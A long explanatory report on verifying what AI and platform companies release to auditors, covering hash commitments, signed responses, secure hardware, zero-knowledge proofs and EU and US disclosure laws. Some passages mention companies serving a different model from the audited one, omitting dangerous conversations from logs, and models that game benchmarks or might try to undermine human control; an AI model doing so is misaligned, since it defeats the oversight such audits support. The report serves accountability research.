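Most of these faults were found because somebody had a second source. Donated records are a particularly good one because the company did not choose them, but they are useful only if the auditor can find the same records in the release. TikTok puts a video's number in its web address and lets researchers look videos up by that number. Meta's research tool gives every post a new identifier and doesn't accept web addresses, so Bekavac and Mayer had to match posts with automated searches and check ambiguous cases by hand.

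Auditors also can't use donated records to confirm a release that covers only a small sample of users. If a chatbot company releases the conversations of one user in 1,000 and an auditor has records from 300 donors, there is only a 26 percent chance that the sample includes any of them. When a donor is absent, the auditor can't tell whether the company left them out deliberately or by chance. For the check to work, the company would have to freeze its full log and let donors confirm that they are in it before anyone draws the sample.

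Donations can also show that a published figure is correct but narrow. In 2021, Facebook published rankings of its most popular content using a measure similar to reach, the number of people who see an item at least once. The Markup's *How We Investigated Facebook's Most Popular Content* (2021) used feeds from a panel of 1,315 people to count impressions, the total number of times that links from a site appeared. A site that appears once for each of 100 people has a reach of 100 and 100 impressions, while one that appears 20 times for each of 10 people has a reach of 10 and 200 impressions. Many sensationalist news and opinion sites appeared more often in the panel's feeds than mainstream news did. Facebook's ranking was not false, but readers could easily have drawn the wrong conclusion from it.

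### Inspecting raw logs without warning

An inspector with access to a company's systems can check a release without volunteers, by picking records at random from the raw log, which the servers write as they handle requests, and looking for them in the release. If a release omits half of all users, as Facebook's did for the United States, the chance that ten randomly chosen users all appear in it is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1 percent. The inspector should also check records from the release against the raw log, which can reveal entries that the company altered or invented.

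The visit has to be a surprise because a company with notice could edit the log or prepare a clean copy. Inspectors can also check the log by using the product from ordinary accounts beforehand and then searching for their own conversations. If any are missing, the log is incomplete. The company's staff will probably run the searches, so inspectors also need enough technical skill to confirm that the database on the screen is the one the live servers write to.

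Few auditors of AI systems could make such a visit. Zaccour and colleagues point out that finance has audit authorities with a legal right to information, and that AI has no equivalent.

### Hashes published in advance

A company can make later tampering with its records detectable, without showing them to anyone, by publishing a hash commitment before an audit. The commitment is a short fingerprint of the records, produced by a hash function, which can take data of any length.

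The toy hash function in this example is simple enough to check by hand. To hash two numbers *a* and *b*, calculate 311*a* + 573*b* and keep the last three digits. Suppose a lender makes four decisions, writes 1 for an approval and 0 for a rejection, and hashes each decision with a random number:

| Applicant | Decision | Random number | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 402 | 657 |
| B | 0 | 115 | 895 |
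| C | 0 | 769 | 637 |
| D | 1 | 225 | 236 |

For C, the calculation is 311 × 0 + 573 × 769 = 440,637, so the hash is 637. The lender then combines the hashes in pairs. A's and B's hashes give 162, and C's and D's give 335. Hashing 162 and 335 together gives 337, which the lender publishes that day.

Months later, a regulator asks about applicant C. The lender sends C's decision (0), C's random number (769), D's hash (236) and the combined hash for A and B (162). The regulator recalculates 637, then 335, then 337. The last number matches the published value, so the lender has not changed C's record. The regulator has learned nothing about the other three decisions.

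If the lender instead claims that it approved C, the same steps give 948, then 056, then 470, so the regulator sees that this is not the record the lender committed to.

The toy function is easy to cheat because it has only 1,000 possible results. If the lender also changes C's random number from 769 to 662, C's hash is 637 again and the false record passes. A real function such as SHA-256 has 2²⁵⁶ possible results, and nobody knows a practical way to find such a substitute. The random numbers protect privacy. Without them, anyone who saw C's hash could hash both possible decisions and see which one matched.

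Arranging the hashes in pairs like this produces a Merkle tree, and the final value is its root. The method suits large logs because each extra level doubles the number of records the tree can hold. For a million records, the company needs to send only about 20 hashes to prove that one of them is in the log.

A commitment shows only that the data have not changed since the company published the hash. A hash of Facebook's faulty dataset would have matched, because half of the users were missing before the researchers received it. Frequent commitments help more, because a company that publishes a root every day has to decide what to falsify before it knows what an auditor will ask.

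Hashes would also have helped with Llama 4. If Arena had received the weights and published their hash, anyone could have hashed the files that Meta released and seen that they differed from Arena's. But even a trivial change to the weights would have changed the hash.

### Signed responses

A company can claim that a donor made up the records they donated, and hashes alone can't disprove this. A digital signature would settle the dispute. The company keeps a secret key and publishes a matching public one. Each time its chatbot replies, the server uses the secret key to sign the question, the reply, the time and the version. Anyone can check the signature with the public key, and changing a single character makes the check fail.

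Signatures are most useful when combined with published hashes. The signed receipt can contain the company's promise to include the conversation in that day's log. If a user has a valid receipt and the company cannot show that the conversation is in the published Merkle tree, the user can prove to anyone that the company broke its promise.

The chat app would have to store these receipts automatically, since few users would do it themselves. If the signature covers the whole conversation as one block of text, a donor who deletes a name to protect privacy makes the signature invalid. If the server instead hashes each message separately and signs the root of the hash tree, donors can hide some messages and still prove that the rest are genuine. A receipt would also make a leaked conversation harder for the user to deny.

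A signature proves that the company's server sent the reply, but not that the version number in the receipt is true, because the server will sign whatever the company's software gives it.

### Secure hardware that attests which program ran

Some processors have a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, that even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter. When a program starts there, the chip hashes it and signs the hash with a key that the manufacturer built in. An auditor can compare this hash with the hash of the program they tested. This process is called remote attestation.

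Running a model in protected memory adds little computing time compared with cryptographic proof. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) cites tests in which two older image classifiers, VGG-16 and AlexNet, took 1.05 to 2.13 times as long to run with this protection as without it. Those tests used an early Intel design with at most 256 megabytes of protected memory, a limit that newer server chips have largely removed.

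The auditor has to trust the chip's manufacturer, and a flaw in the chip can undermine both secrecy and the attestation. Like a version identifier, the hash must also cover the system prompt and everything else that affects the reply. An attestation covers only the server that produced it. When Anthropic misrouted some requests in 2025, a valid attestation from a healthy server would not have revealed that other servers were giving users worse answers.

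### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets a company prove that a calculation is correct while keeping part of it secret. Suppose a lender scores applicants by multiplying each of two values by its own secret weight and adding the results. The lender publishes a hash commitment to the weights. For an applicant with the values 3 and 2, it reports a score of 23. The proof shows an auditor that the committed weights give 3*w₁* + 2*w₂* = 23, but does not reveal whether the weights are 5 and 4, 7 and 1, or some other pair.

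A neural network is a much longer calculation of the same sort. The software rewrites this calculation as additions and multiplications, with lookup tables for steps that don't fit that form, such as replacing negative numbers with zero. It then encodes the whole calculation as a polynomial. Two different polynomials agree at relatively few points, so the auditor can detect an error by checking a few random points, without repeating the calculation.

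Checking such a proof is quick, but producing it is slow. Scaramuzza and colleagues measured the times for small models on an Apple workstation and took the figure for a language model from earlier work:

| Model | Parameters | Method | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income prediction (logistic regression) | 110 | No proof | 0.000005 seconds |
| Income prediction (logistic regression) | 110 | Zero-knowledge proof | 0.6 seconds |
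| Credit risk (small neural network) | 7,800 | Zero-knowledge proof | 0.7 seconds |
| Image classifier (MobileNet-v2) | 3.5 million | Zero-knowledge proof | 7.8 seconds |
| Llama 2 | 7 billion | Joint computation with hidden test inputs | 22 seconds per token |

For the smallest model, the proof takes more than 100,000 times as long as the prediction. An auditor verifying a single loan decision can easily wait 0.6 seconds for the proof, but a lender handling thousands of requests a second can't prove every decision this way.

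The times for MobileNet-v2 are a poor guide to the times for larger models. Scaramuzza and colleagues tested five versions, and all took about 7.8 seconds, even though the largest does about 30 times as much arithmetic as the smallest. They explain that the software padded every version to the same size. A model too big for that size would take longer, and Llama 2 has 2,000 times as many parameters as the largest version they tested.

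In the method in the last row, several parties run the model together, each seeing only scrambled data. They mix in test inputs at random to catch a substituted model, instead of using a full zero-knowledge proof. The guarantee is statistical, and it fails if the parties collude. At 22 seconds per token, a 500-token reply would take about three hours.

A company can save money by proving its answers to only a random sample of requests. When Scaramuzza and colleagues proved one request in 100 for the smallest model, the proving time averaged over all requests fell from about 0.6 seconds to 0.006. The company must commit to all its answers before it learns which ones it has to prove.

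These proofs apply to a slightly rounded version of the model, because the method needs whole numbers. The rounding can introduce relative errors of up to about 0.1 percent, enough to change a decision very close to the threshold.

A larger problem, which Scaramuzza and colleagues acknowledge, is that a company could commit to the audited model, produce valid proofs about it, and run a different one for customers. They compare this to the 2015 Volkswagen scandal, in which cars' software behaved differently during emissions tests. To guard against it, they suggest attestation from the live servers, or a chain of hashes that links every input and output to the committed model.

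### Records that the company never logged

Cryptography can prove which model produced an output, but it provides no evidence about conversations that were never logged. Suppose a chatbot has 1,000 conversations in a day and gives dangerous advice in 10 of them. If the company's software drops those 10 before it writes the log, the company can publish a hash of the other 990 and prove that the approved model wrote every logged reply and that none of them was dangerous. Both proofs are valid, but the auditor will conclude that the failure rate was zero when it was 1 percent.

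Conversations can be missing from the log by accident, for example if a server crashes before it saves a conversation or if engineers forget to connect a new phone app to the logging system. Secure hardware would help only if the program it attests also writes the log and every request has to pass through that program.

To find the missing conversations, an auditor needs evidence from outside the log, such as users' signed receipts or the auditor's own test conversations. Receipts from 299 randomly chosen conversations would give the auditor a 95 percent chance of having at least one from the missing 1 percent. But if the missing conversations all came from an app that didn't issue receipts, even a million receipts from other apps would all match the log.

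## What companies must release in different domains

Outsiders can study a company's records only if the company keeps them and has to share them, which usually depends on the law. Legal rules differ in which records they cover, how detailed the records must be and who may see them. These differences largely explain why outsiders know a lot about American mortgages and very little about chatbot conversations.

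### The EU's rules for large platforms

The broadest access rules are in the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online services. Its strictest duties apply to platforms and search engines that the European Commission has designated as "very large" because they have at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. These companies must assess the "systemic risks" of their services, which include the spread of illegal content and harm to elections, fundamental rights, minors and mental health.

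The companies must make some records public. One is a searchable archive of the advertisements they have shown, according to the European Commission's *The Digital Services Act*. Others are the yearly risk assessments and the reports of outside auditors. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) describes building a tool that lets AI assistants search these documents, because they are so long and legalistic. Platforms also send an entry to a public database each time they remove or restrict a user's content. Because these entries and the platforms' own transparency reports were both public, Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci could compare the two for *The DSA's Transparency Database*. They analysed 353 million entries from the database's first 100 days and found many inconsistencies with the reports, most of them at X.

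Regulators can demand any data they need to check whether a company complies. Researchers have two narrower rights. Article 40(12) covers data that are publicly accessible on the service, such as public posts and their view counts, and Article 40(4) covers data that only the company can see.

### Publicly accessible data and the case against X

Under Article 40(12), researchers apply directly to the company, according to *Vetted Researcher Data Access* by Coimisiún na Meán, the Irish regulator. Applicants need not work at a university (non-profit groups can apply), but they must be independent of commercial interests and study systemic risks in the EU. Each company judges its own applicants, so approval rates vary widely. X rejects about three quarters of applications, while TikTok approves about three quarters, according to a conference report on media researcher Axel Bruns's blog, Snurblog.

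In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, the first fine under the DSA. Of this, €40 million was for failures under Article 40(12), according to *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access* (Bekavac and Palmieri, 2026). X had interpreted eligibility too narrowly, reviewed researchers' applications badly, and limited how much data they could collect and for how long. Its terms of service also forbade them from collecting data themselves. The decision established that a platform may not use prices to restrict research, reject people because of their affiliation or location, or ban scraping by contract (Digital Watch, *EU decision regulates researcher access to data under the DSA*). X had argued that the data were confidential, but Bekavac and Palmieri point out that it sold equivalent access to anyone who paid $5,000 a month.

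X's first proposed remedies were inadequate, and the European Commission accepted a revised plan in mid-July 2026 (Samuel, 2026, *X's Data Access Remedies Are a Win for Researchers*). X promised to screen applications faster and more accurately, give eligible researchers free access, and change its terms so they no longer prohibit these researchers from scraping public data. It has six months to do this and must then submit an independent audit (European Commission, 2026, *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act*). The board of national regulators that advises the Commission had found the audit measures, and therefore the whole plan, insufficient. The Commission accepted the plan after clarifying several points that X must take into account.

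The plan deals mainly with who gets access and is much vaguer about what data they get. X promised "appropriate volumes of data", which nobody has defined. The DSA doesn't define "publicly accessible" either, and Bekavac and Palmieri report that Meta has changed its own definition three times since it launched its research tool. Bekavac and Mayer found that research tools can omit much of what users see even when they work as intended. For example, Instagram Stories disappear after 24 hours, but Meta's tool can take up to four days to collect new posts, so researchers never receive the Stories.

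The promise about scraping may matter more, because researchers can compare scraped pages with the official data. But X has promised only not to forbid scraping in its contracts, and it could still block researchers' software by technical means. The audit may establish little, since Bekavac and Palmieri observe that auditors under the DSA have mostly checked whether procedures exist. They add that X changed auditors after receiving the only critical report in the first round of audits. They want X's auditor to compare the research tool's data with what users see, and their own work on Instagram and TikTok shows that this is feasible.

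### Non-public data for vetted researchers

Article 40(4) lets researchers request records that scraping can't reach, such as what each user saw or how the company tested a new feature. Each EU country has a regulator for the DSA, called a Digital Services Coordinator, and the coordinator in the country where the company has its EU base makes the final decision on the request. For most of the large platforms, that country is Ireland.

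The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) sets out the steps:

1. The researchers apply through an online portal, either to the coordinator in their own country, which gives a first opinion, or directly to the one that will decide. They must show that they belong to a research organisation, are independent of commercial interests, have disclosed their funding and can protect the data. They must also show that they need the data for research on systemic risks in the EU, and promise to publish the results free of charge.
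2. The deciding coordinator has 80 working days to accept or reject the application, and can take longer if it gives reasons.
3. If it accepts, it sends the company a "reasoned request", which sets the dates of access and the security conditions. For sensitive data, it can require researchers to work in a secure environment that the data never leave. It also publishes a summary of the request.
4. The company has 15 days to ask for changes, on the grounds that it doesn't have the data or that access would seriously endanger security or confidential information. Commercial interests can justify stricter conditions but not an automatic refusal. The coordinator has another 15 days to decide.
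5. A company that still objects can ask for mediation within five working days. The coordinator may decline. If it agrees, the two sides have 20 working days to appoint a mediator and begin, and the mediation can last up to 40 more. The company pays for it, and if it fails, the coordinator's decision stands.
6. The company provides the data with the documentation needed to understand them, such as lists of what each field means and logs of changes. It may not restrict which analytical software the researchers use, or make them delete or refresh their data unless the request includes that condition.

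If everyone uses the full time allowed, these steps take about 33 weeks, not counting any court case. That delay may be acceptable for a study of a past election, but in a study of a chatbot, the company would often have replaced the version being studied by the time the data arrived.

The last step could let vetted researchers keep a fixed copy of their data, which TikTok's rules for its research API don't allow.

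Approval has been hard to get. In *If at first you don't succeed*, Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) describe applying on the day the portal opened in October 2025. Their team, two computer scientists and a lawyer from two Dutch universities, wanted to study how paid influencers and live streams on TikTok had promoted candidates in Romania's 2024 presidential election. They asked for public posts that they couldn't retrieve reliably through TikTok's API, and for non-public records, including posts users had reported and TikTok's internal moderation guidelines. The Irish regulator rejected the application in February 2026 for failing five of the seven conditions.

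Some of the reasons were procedural. The team could not prove that its members worked at universities, because their documents were in a language that the Irish regulator doesn't accept. Others were more substantial, including that the team had not sufficiently justified the data and time period it wanted. Goanta and Iamnitchi blame themselves for treating the application like a research grant proposal, when it was a legal procedure whose outcome a company could challenge in court. They now recommend involving a university's lawyers, data protection officer and security staff from the start, which few researchers can easily arrange.

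Coordinators across the EU had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026) reports that in September, Katrin Weller of the German social science institute GESIS told a conference that regulators had not yet approved any. Article 40(4) had therefore produced no findings about any platform nearly a year after the portal opened.

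### The undefined word "data"

Neither the DSA nor the Commission's regulation defines "data". *Regulating a floating signifier* (Annabell, 2026) reports that companies have used this gap to argue for narrow readings. Booking.com and Amazon wanted "data" to mean only raw numerical datasets, while X objected to giving researchers raw data. Meta argued that companies should not have to create records they don't already keep.

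The introduction to the Commission's regulation supports a broader reading. Its examples of what researchers can request include the content that individual users saw, data used to personalise recommendations, the results of A/B tests (experiments that show different users different versions of a feature), and logs of changes to moderation systems. According to the regulation, the list is open and expected to change.

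Each company must also publish a catalogue of its data, but Weller called the catalogues underdeveloped and highly superficial. Meta and Google mostly link to datasets and APIs they already offer, while the online shop Zalando lists A/B tests and moderation documents, according to Annabell. Researchers can request data that isn't in a catalogue, but they will have trouble describing a record precisely enough to satisfy a regulator if they don't know it exists.

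Meta's objection is the most important one for audits of AI systems. A company can ask a coordinator to change a request if the data don't exist. If a chatbot's operator never recorded which replies its filter blocked, Article 40(4) probably can't require the operator to reconstruct that record.

### AlgorithmWatch's request about AI Overviews

AI Overviews are AI-written summaries that Google places above its search results. AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin non-profit, fears that people will read the summaries and stop visiting the news sites the summaries draw on. In late October 2025 it used Article 40(4) to ask how many people still visit a website after a search and how many stay on Google's pages. It sent the request to the German coordinator, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Are Google AI Overviews killing media pluralism?*.

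The status of this request is unclear. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) wrote in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* on 4 September that AlgorithmWatch was already using vetted access, but Weller stated 12 days later that no application had succeeded. AlgorithmWatch itself describes only a request. According to the trade publication PPC Land (2026), applicants withdrew six of the eight researcher applications that the German coordinator had received by the end of 2025.

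Outsiders can partly answer AlgorithmWatch's question without Google. The Pew Research Center studied 900 American adults' browsing records from March 2025 and found that they clicked on an ordinary search result in 8 percent of visits to a page with an AI summary, and in 15 percent of visits to a page without one. But Google may show summaries more often for simple questions, where people would not have clicked on a result anyway. Totals from Google would have the same weakness, even if they covered every user in the EU. The best evidence would come from an A/B test in which Google showed the summary to a random half of the people who made the same kind of search. If Google has run such a test, vetted researchers can request the results.

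### ChatGPT becomes a "very large search engine"

On 31 August 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, the first AI chatbot in that category. OpenAI had reported that ChatGPT's search function averaged about 159.1 million monthly users in the EU over the six months to March 2026, more than three times the threshold for designation (Hajdari, in *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*). The Commission publishes this figure without endorsing OpenAI's counting method.

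January 2027 is the most reliable date for the start of the new duties, though news reports differ. The Commission's press release, as MLex's *ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox receive designations under EU’s DSA* (2026) summarised it that day, gave the end of November, but that would be only three months after the company received notice, and the law allows four. PPC Land gave the end of December. Another version of the release, republished as the European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*, gives OpenAI four months, "i.e. by January 2027". This version appears to be a corrected text, since it also changes which country supervises Reddit. The law firm Slaughter and May also gives January.

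It is unclear how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. Many conversations don't involve a web search, and the 159.1 million figure counts only people who used one. The Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that qualifies as a search engine because it can answer questions by searching the web. Vermeulen and Lemoine note that the decision doesn't appear to separate ChatGPT's functions, and that it remains to be seen whether the Commission will ever designate the chat function itself. They think ordinary chat could still fall under the rules, because OpenAI must assess risks from its search service and "its related systems", and the model that answers search questions also runs the chat.

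This affects which studies researchers can do. A study of which news sites ChatGPT cites is clearly about the search engine. But a study of conversations in which the chatbot reinforced a user's delusions, like the one Moore and colleagues did with donated records, may involve chats that include no search at all. Vetted researchers could request a sample of those logs if the chats count as part of a related system, but otherwise OpenAI could argue that the law doesn't cover the request.

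The right to publicly accessible data will probably help researchers less with chatbots than with social media. Thousands of people see the same public video on TikTok, but only one user sees a ChatGPT conversation unless they share it. Researchers might argue that answers anyone could get by asking are public too, and that OpenAI therefore can't forbid automated test questions in its terms. The decision against X doesn't settle this, because it concerned posts that already existed, and a chatbot produces an answer only when somebody asks for it.

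OpenAI will have to publish a risk assessment, an outside audit and an archive of the advertisements it shows in ChatGPT, and regulators can demand more.

### Hiring software in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, requires employers to publish a summary of the yearly bias audit of their automated hiring tools. The summary includes the number of applicants in each sex and race category and each category's impact ratio, which is its selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any category. If a tool selects 40 percent of men and 30 percent of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. The law sets no minimum ratio, although the usual US threshold is 0.8.

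Employers' audit summaries report totals, which Zaccour and colleagues found good enough for detecting disparities between the groups counted. But few employers publish them. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. They found audit summaries from 18 and the required notices to applicants from 13.

The other 373 did not necessarily break the law. It applies only when a tool substantially assists or replaces a human decision, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs does. Outsiders can't tell whether an employer has no such tool, has decided its tool is exempt, or has ignored the law. The published ratios are also a poor guide to hiring software in general, because an employer with an embarrassing result has a reason to conclude that the law doesn't apply to it.

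Enforcement has done little to resolve this. In December 2025, New York State's comptroller reported that the city department responsible for the law had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations.

### Mortgage lending in the United States

Under the US Home Mortgage Disclosure Act, most mortgage lenders report every application to the government, with the applicant's race, sex and income, the amount requested and the decision. Anyone can download a version of these records with one row per application. To protect applicants' privacy, the public version gives ages in bands, rounds loan amounts and leaves out credit scores, which regulators receive.

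The missing credit scores have greatly affected what outsiders could conclude. In 2021, The Markup analysed more than two million applications from 2019 and reported that lenders were 80 percent more likely to reject Black applicants than White applicants with similar finances. Lenders objected that the analysis didn't include credit scores. *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* (2022), by the Federal Reserve economists Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo, used the confidential version of the data and found that credit scores and other measures of risk explained most of the difference in rejection rates. A gap of 1 to 2 percentage points remained, and the economists thought that risks missing from their data explained at least part of it.

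The two results differ less in size than their wording suggests. If lenders rejected 5 percent of White applicants, an 80 percent higher rate would be 9 percent, a gap of 4 points. The studies also covered different kinds of loans. Journalists could use the public records to find a disparity and name individual lenders, but only people with access to the confidential field could check the main alternative explanation. Even with that access, they could not show that credit scores themselves are fair.

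### Automated driving in the United States

Since 2021, the US road safety regulator NHTSA has required companies to report certain crashes if an automated system was driving at the time or in the 30 seconds before. The requirement covers both driverless cars and driver-assistance systems, such as Tesla's Autopilot, that steer and brake while a human supervises. NHTSA publishes a record of each crash, but companies can ask it to withhold the details an auditor would most need to work out the cause: the description of what happened, the software version, and whether the car was in conditions the system was designed for.

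The first release of driver-assistance crash data, in 2022, listed 392 crashes, 273 of them involving Teslas. Tesla had many more cars with driver assistance on the road, and they send crash data to the company automatically, whereas other manufacturers often learn of a crash only if a customer complains. The count therefore doesn't show that Teslas were more dangerous. The order requiring these reports does not require companies to publish how far their cars have driven, so the reports alone can't be used to calculate a crash rate.

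Some companies fill this gap voluntarily. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, publishes its mileage. In a 2025 study, Kusano and colleagues at Waymo combined federal crash reports with data from 56.7 million miles of driving and found that its taxis had about 85 percent fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers would have had. Outsiders can repeat most of that calculation, but they have to rely on Waymo's own mileage figures.

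NHTSA relaxed its crash-reporting order in June 2025. Companies now have five days instead of one to report a serious crash. They no longer have to report a driver-assistance crash just because a car needed towing, and they can leave out minor crashes of driverless cars that cause less than $1,000 of damage. If reported crashes fell in the second half of 2025, a researcher would have to separate the effect of safer driving from that of looser rules, for instance by counting only the crashes that both versions of the order cover.

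### Medical devices in the United States

Manufacturers of medical devices, including devices that use AI, must tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) when they learn that a device may have contributed to a death or serious injury, or has malfunctioned in a way that could cause one. They usually have 30 days to report. The FDA publishes the reports, with a description of the event but without patients' names.

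Incident reports about medical devices describe individual failures well but often miss the failures that matter most for AI, which are those nobody notices at the time. A nurse notices when a pump stops, but nobody may notice when software overlooks a tumour, and a doctor who finds the tumour a year later may not connect it with the software. Handley and colleagues (2024) read 429 reports about devices that use AI. They judged that AI may have contributed to 108 of the events, and that 148 reports contained too little information to tell.

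Nobody can calculate a failure rate from the FDA's public reports on medical devices, because many failures go unreported and the database doesn't show how often doctors use each device. The FDA also let some manufacturers send reports of known problems to a separate, non-public database, as Kaiser Health News revealed in 2019. That database contained nearly 10,000 reports about surgical staplers for 2016, compared with 84 in the public one. The FDA ended the programme and released the old reports.

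### Logs under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, the bloc's general law on artificial intelligence, covers a step before release by requiring some companies to keep logs. The requirement applies to "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or decides whether someone gets credit. These systems must record events automatically throughout their lifetime, and both the developer and the organisation using the system must keep any logs they control for at least six months.

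The law requires logs to help identify risks and monitor how the system works, but it lists specific contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition. Those contents include the time of each use and the input that produced a match. A hiring tool's log could therefore satisfy the law and still lack something an auditor needs, such as which version of the model made each decision.

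National authorities can demand the logs, documentation and training data. They can also demand the source code, but only if they need it to assess whether the system complies and if testing and documentation have proved insufficient. Developers must report serious incidents, usually within 15 days, or within 10 days if someone has died. The Act gives researchers and journalists no access to any of this, and officials who receive it must keep it confidential.

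The EU amended the law in 2026 to give companies more time to comply. The duties for high-risk systems were due to begin on 2 August 2026. They now begin on 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. Until then, companies don't have to keep these logs, so outsiders can't count on learning anything from them.

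General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, have separate rules and an earlier timetable. Developers of the most capable models must report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the rules by demanding documents or testing a model itself, through an API or with deeper access. But an ordinary chatbot is not a high-risk system, so the six-month logging duty doesn't apply to it. The DSA may give vetted researchers a right to ChatGPT records that the AI Act doesn't require OpenAI to create.

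### Incident reports in California

California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, gives the developers it covers 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the state's emergency services office. If an incident creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. The public can't obtain the reports through records requests. From 2027, the office will publish a yearly summary without identifying details, so outsiders may learn how many incidents companies reported but probably not which model was involved.

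Another California law, SB 243, requires operators of companion chatbots to report each year, from July 2027, how many times they referred users to a crisis service. The state will publish the figures. They will be hard to interpret, because a high number could mean that a chatbot recognises distress well or that many of its users are in distress, and the count doesn't include the cases the chatbot missed.

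### Comparing the rules

| Domain | Which records | Level of detail | Who receives them | What outsiders have found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU platforms, public data | Public posts, views and shares | Individual posts, with many fields missing | Researchers the company accepts | What feeds recommend, and large gaps in the research tools |
| EU platforms, non-public data | Potentially any internal record relevant to systemic risks | Set separately for each request | Researchers a regulator approves | Nothing by September 2026 |
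| Hiring, New York City | Bias audit results | Totals by sex and race | Everyone | Very few employers publish them |
| Mortgages, US | Nearly all loan applications | One row per application, without credit scores | Everyone; regulators get the scores | Racial gaps in rejections, mostly explained by risk measures |
| Automated driving, US | Crashes that meet set criteria | One record per crash, some fields withheld | Everyone | Crash counts, and rates where companies publish mileage |
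| Medical devices, US | Deaths, injuries and malfunctions | One report per event | Everyone | Many reports too vague to show whether AI was at fault |
| High-risk AI, EU | Automatic logs and serious incidents | Mostly left to the company | Authorities, from December 2027 | Nothing yet |
| Most capable AI models, California | Critical safety incidents | One report per incident | State officials; the public gets a yearly summary | No summary published yet |

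### Why the needs differ

Some of this variation is historical. Congress passed the mortgage law in 1975 after years of complaints that banks refused to lend in poor and minority neighbourhoods, and no comparable campaign has yet produced such a law for chatbots. But a legislator starting from scratch would still have good reasons to require different records in different domains.

One reason is that some outcomes are much easier to see than others. A car crash leaves damage, witnesses and often a police report, so outsiders can check whether a company has reported it. A rejected job applicant can't tell whether equally good applicants of another race got interviews. A pattern of discrimination shows up only when someone compares many decisions, and both the New York hiring law and the US mortgage law require data that make this possible. Harm from a chatbot can be even harder to see. If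 a user gradually comes to believe something false, both the user and the company may fail to notice.

The frequency and severity of harm determine how much data an auditor needs. An employer may make thousands of similar decisions a year, so a few totals can reveal a serious disparity. Road deaths are far rarer, at about 1.2 per 100 million miles for human drivers in the United States. By the same rule that applies to clean runs of test questions, a driverless fleet would have to cover about 250 million miles without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that it was safer than human drivers. A 1 percent sample of trips would reveal little about fatal crashes, so the regulator has to collect reports of every serious crash, along with the total mileage needed to calculate a rate. Similarly, a random sample of conversations will contain very few of a chatbot's most dangerous replies, so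 incident reports have to supplement it.

Privacy limits how much detail a company can safely release. A mortgage record has a fixed set of fields, and a regulator can round some and remove others while keeping the rest useful. A crash report contains little about a person's private life. A chatbot conversation can contain anything, including health information about people who never used the service, and Zaman and Garimella showed that removing explicit personal details still leaves clues to who the user is. Yet an auditor often needs the text to judge a reply.

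The data a company should release also depends on whether anyone can establish the correct answer. For a tumour-detection program, a biopsy eventually shows whether the software was right, so the most useful release would link each prediction to the patient's later diagnosis. The FDA's incident reports don't include this link. A bank learns whether the people it accepted repaid their loans, but never whether the people it rejected would have. Hiring has the same problem, and managers also disagree about what makes a good employee. Auditors in both domains therefore tend to compare how groups fare, which they can do without knowing the right decision in each case. People ask chatbots some questions that have a right answer, such as whether two drugs are safe together, and others that don't, such as whether to leave a partner. Two careful people reading a conversation of the second kind may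 disagree about whether the reply was harmful. A company's summary that 1 percent of such conversations were harmful is therefore hard to assess unless someone outside the company can read a sample and apply a different standard.

Chatbots are hard to audit in nearly every respect. Their harms are often invisible and sometimes rare but severe, there is no agreed standard for judging many of their answers, and the most useful records are also the most private. Releasing only totals, as in hiring, would hide the serious cases, and releasing individual records, as in mortgages, would make people's conversations public.

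## Who should receive which data

A company can give different parts of its records to different groups. The main candidates are the public, vetted researchers, regulators and embedded evaluators. Most proposals include several of these groups, but people disagree about who should see the most sensitive records and who should decide what everyone else learns from them.

### The case for each recipient

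One argument for giving everyone the evidence is that nobody yet knows how to judge it. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) is about the risk that people lose control of AI systems. Cotra points out that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control, and that companies' safety claims aren't precise enough for an auditor to verify. A good benchmark score may show only that the model learned in training to do well on that benchmark. If a few people study the evidence privately and announce that the risk is low, others can't check their reasoning or improve their methods. In the dispute over GPT-4's arithmetic, the researchers had published their questions, so critics could discover that every test number was prime.

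Cotra's argument covers evidence about risk, such as test results, but it is much weaker for users' conversations, which can expose people even after software has removed their names. For non-public records, the EU's Digital Services Act therefore relies on vetted researchers, who can ask questions that neither the company nor a regulator would have chosen, under conditions that protect the people in the data. In practice, though, nobody had got through the EU's approval process by September 2026.

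Other laws send sensitive records only to officials, as California's does with incident reports. Regulators don't need a company's invitation. They can often punish a company that withholds records, and many already handle confidential material. But the public then depends on the regulator's skill and willingness to act. New York City's regulator, for example, found far fewer problems under the hiring law than the state's auditors did. Brundage and colleagues want private auditors partly because they doubt that governments alone have the technical expertise and speed for this work.

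The fourth option is to let outside evaluators work inside the company. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. A company may use a model internally for months before releasing it, and the risk depends partly on procedures, such as whether the company monitors every copy of the model it runs.

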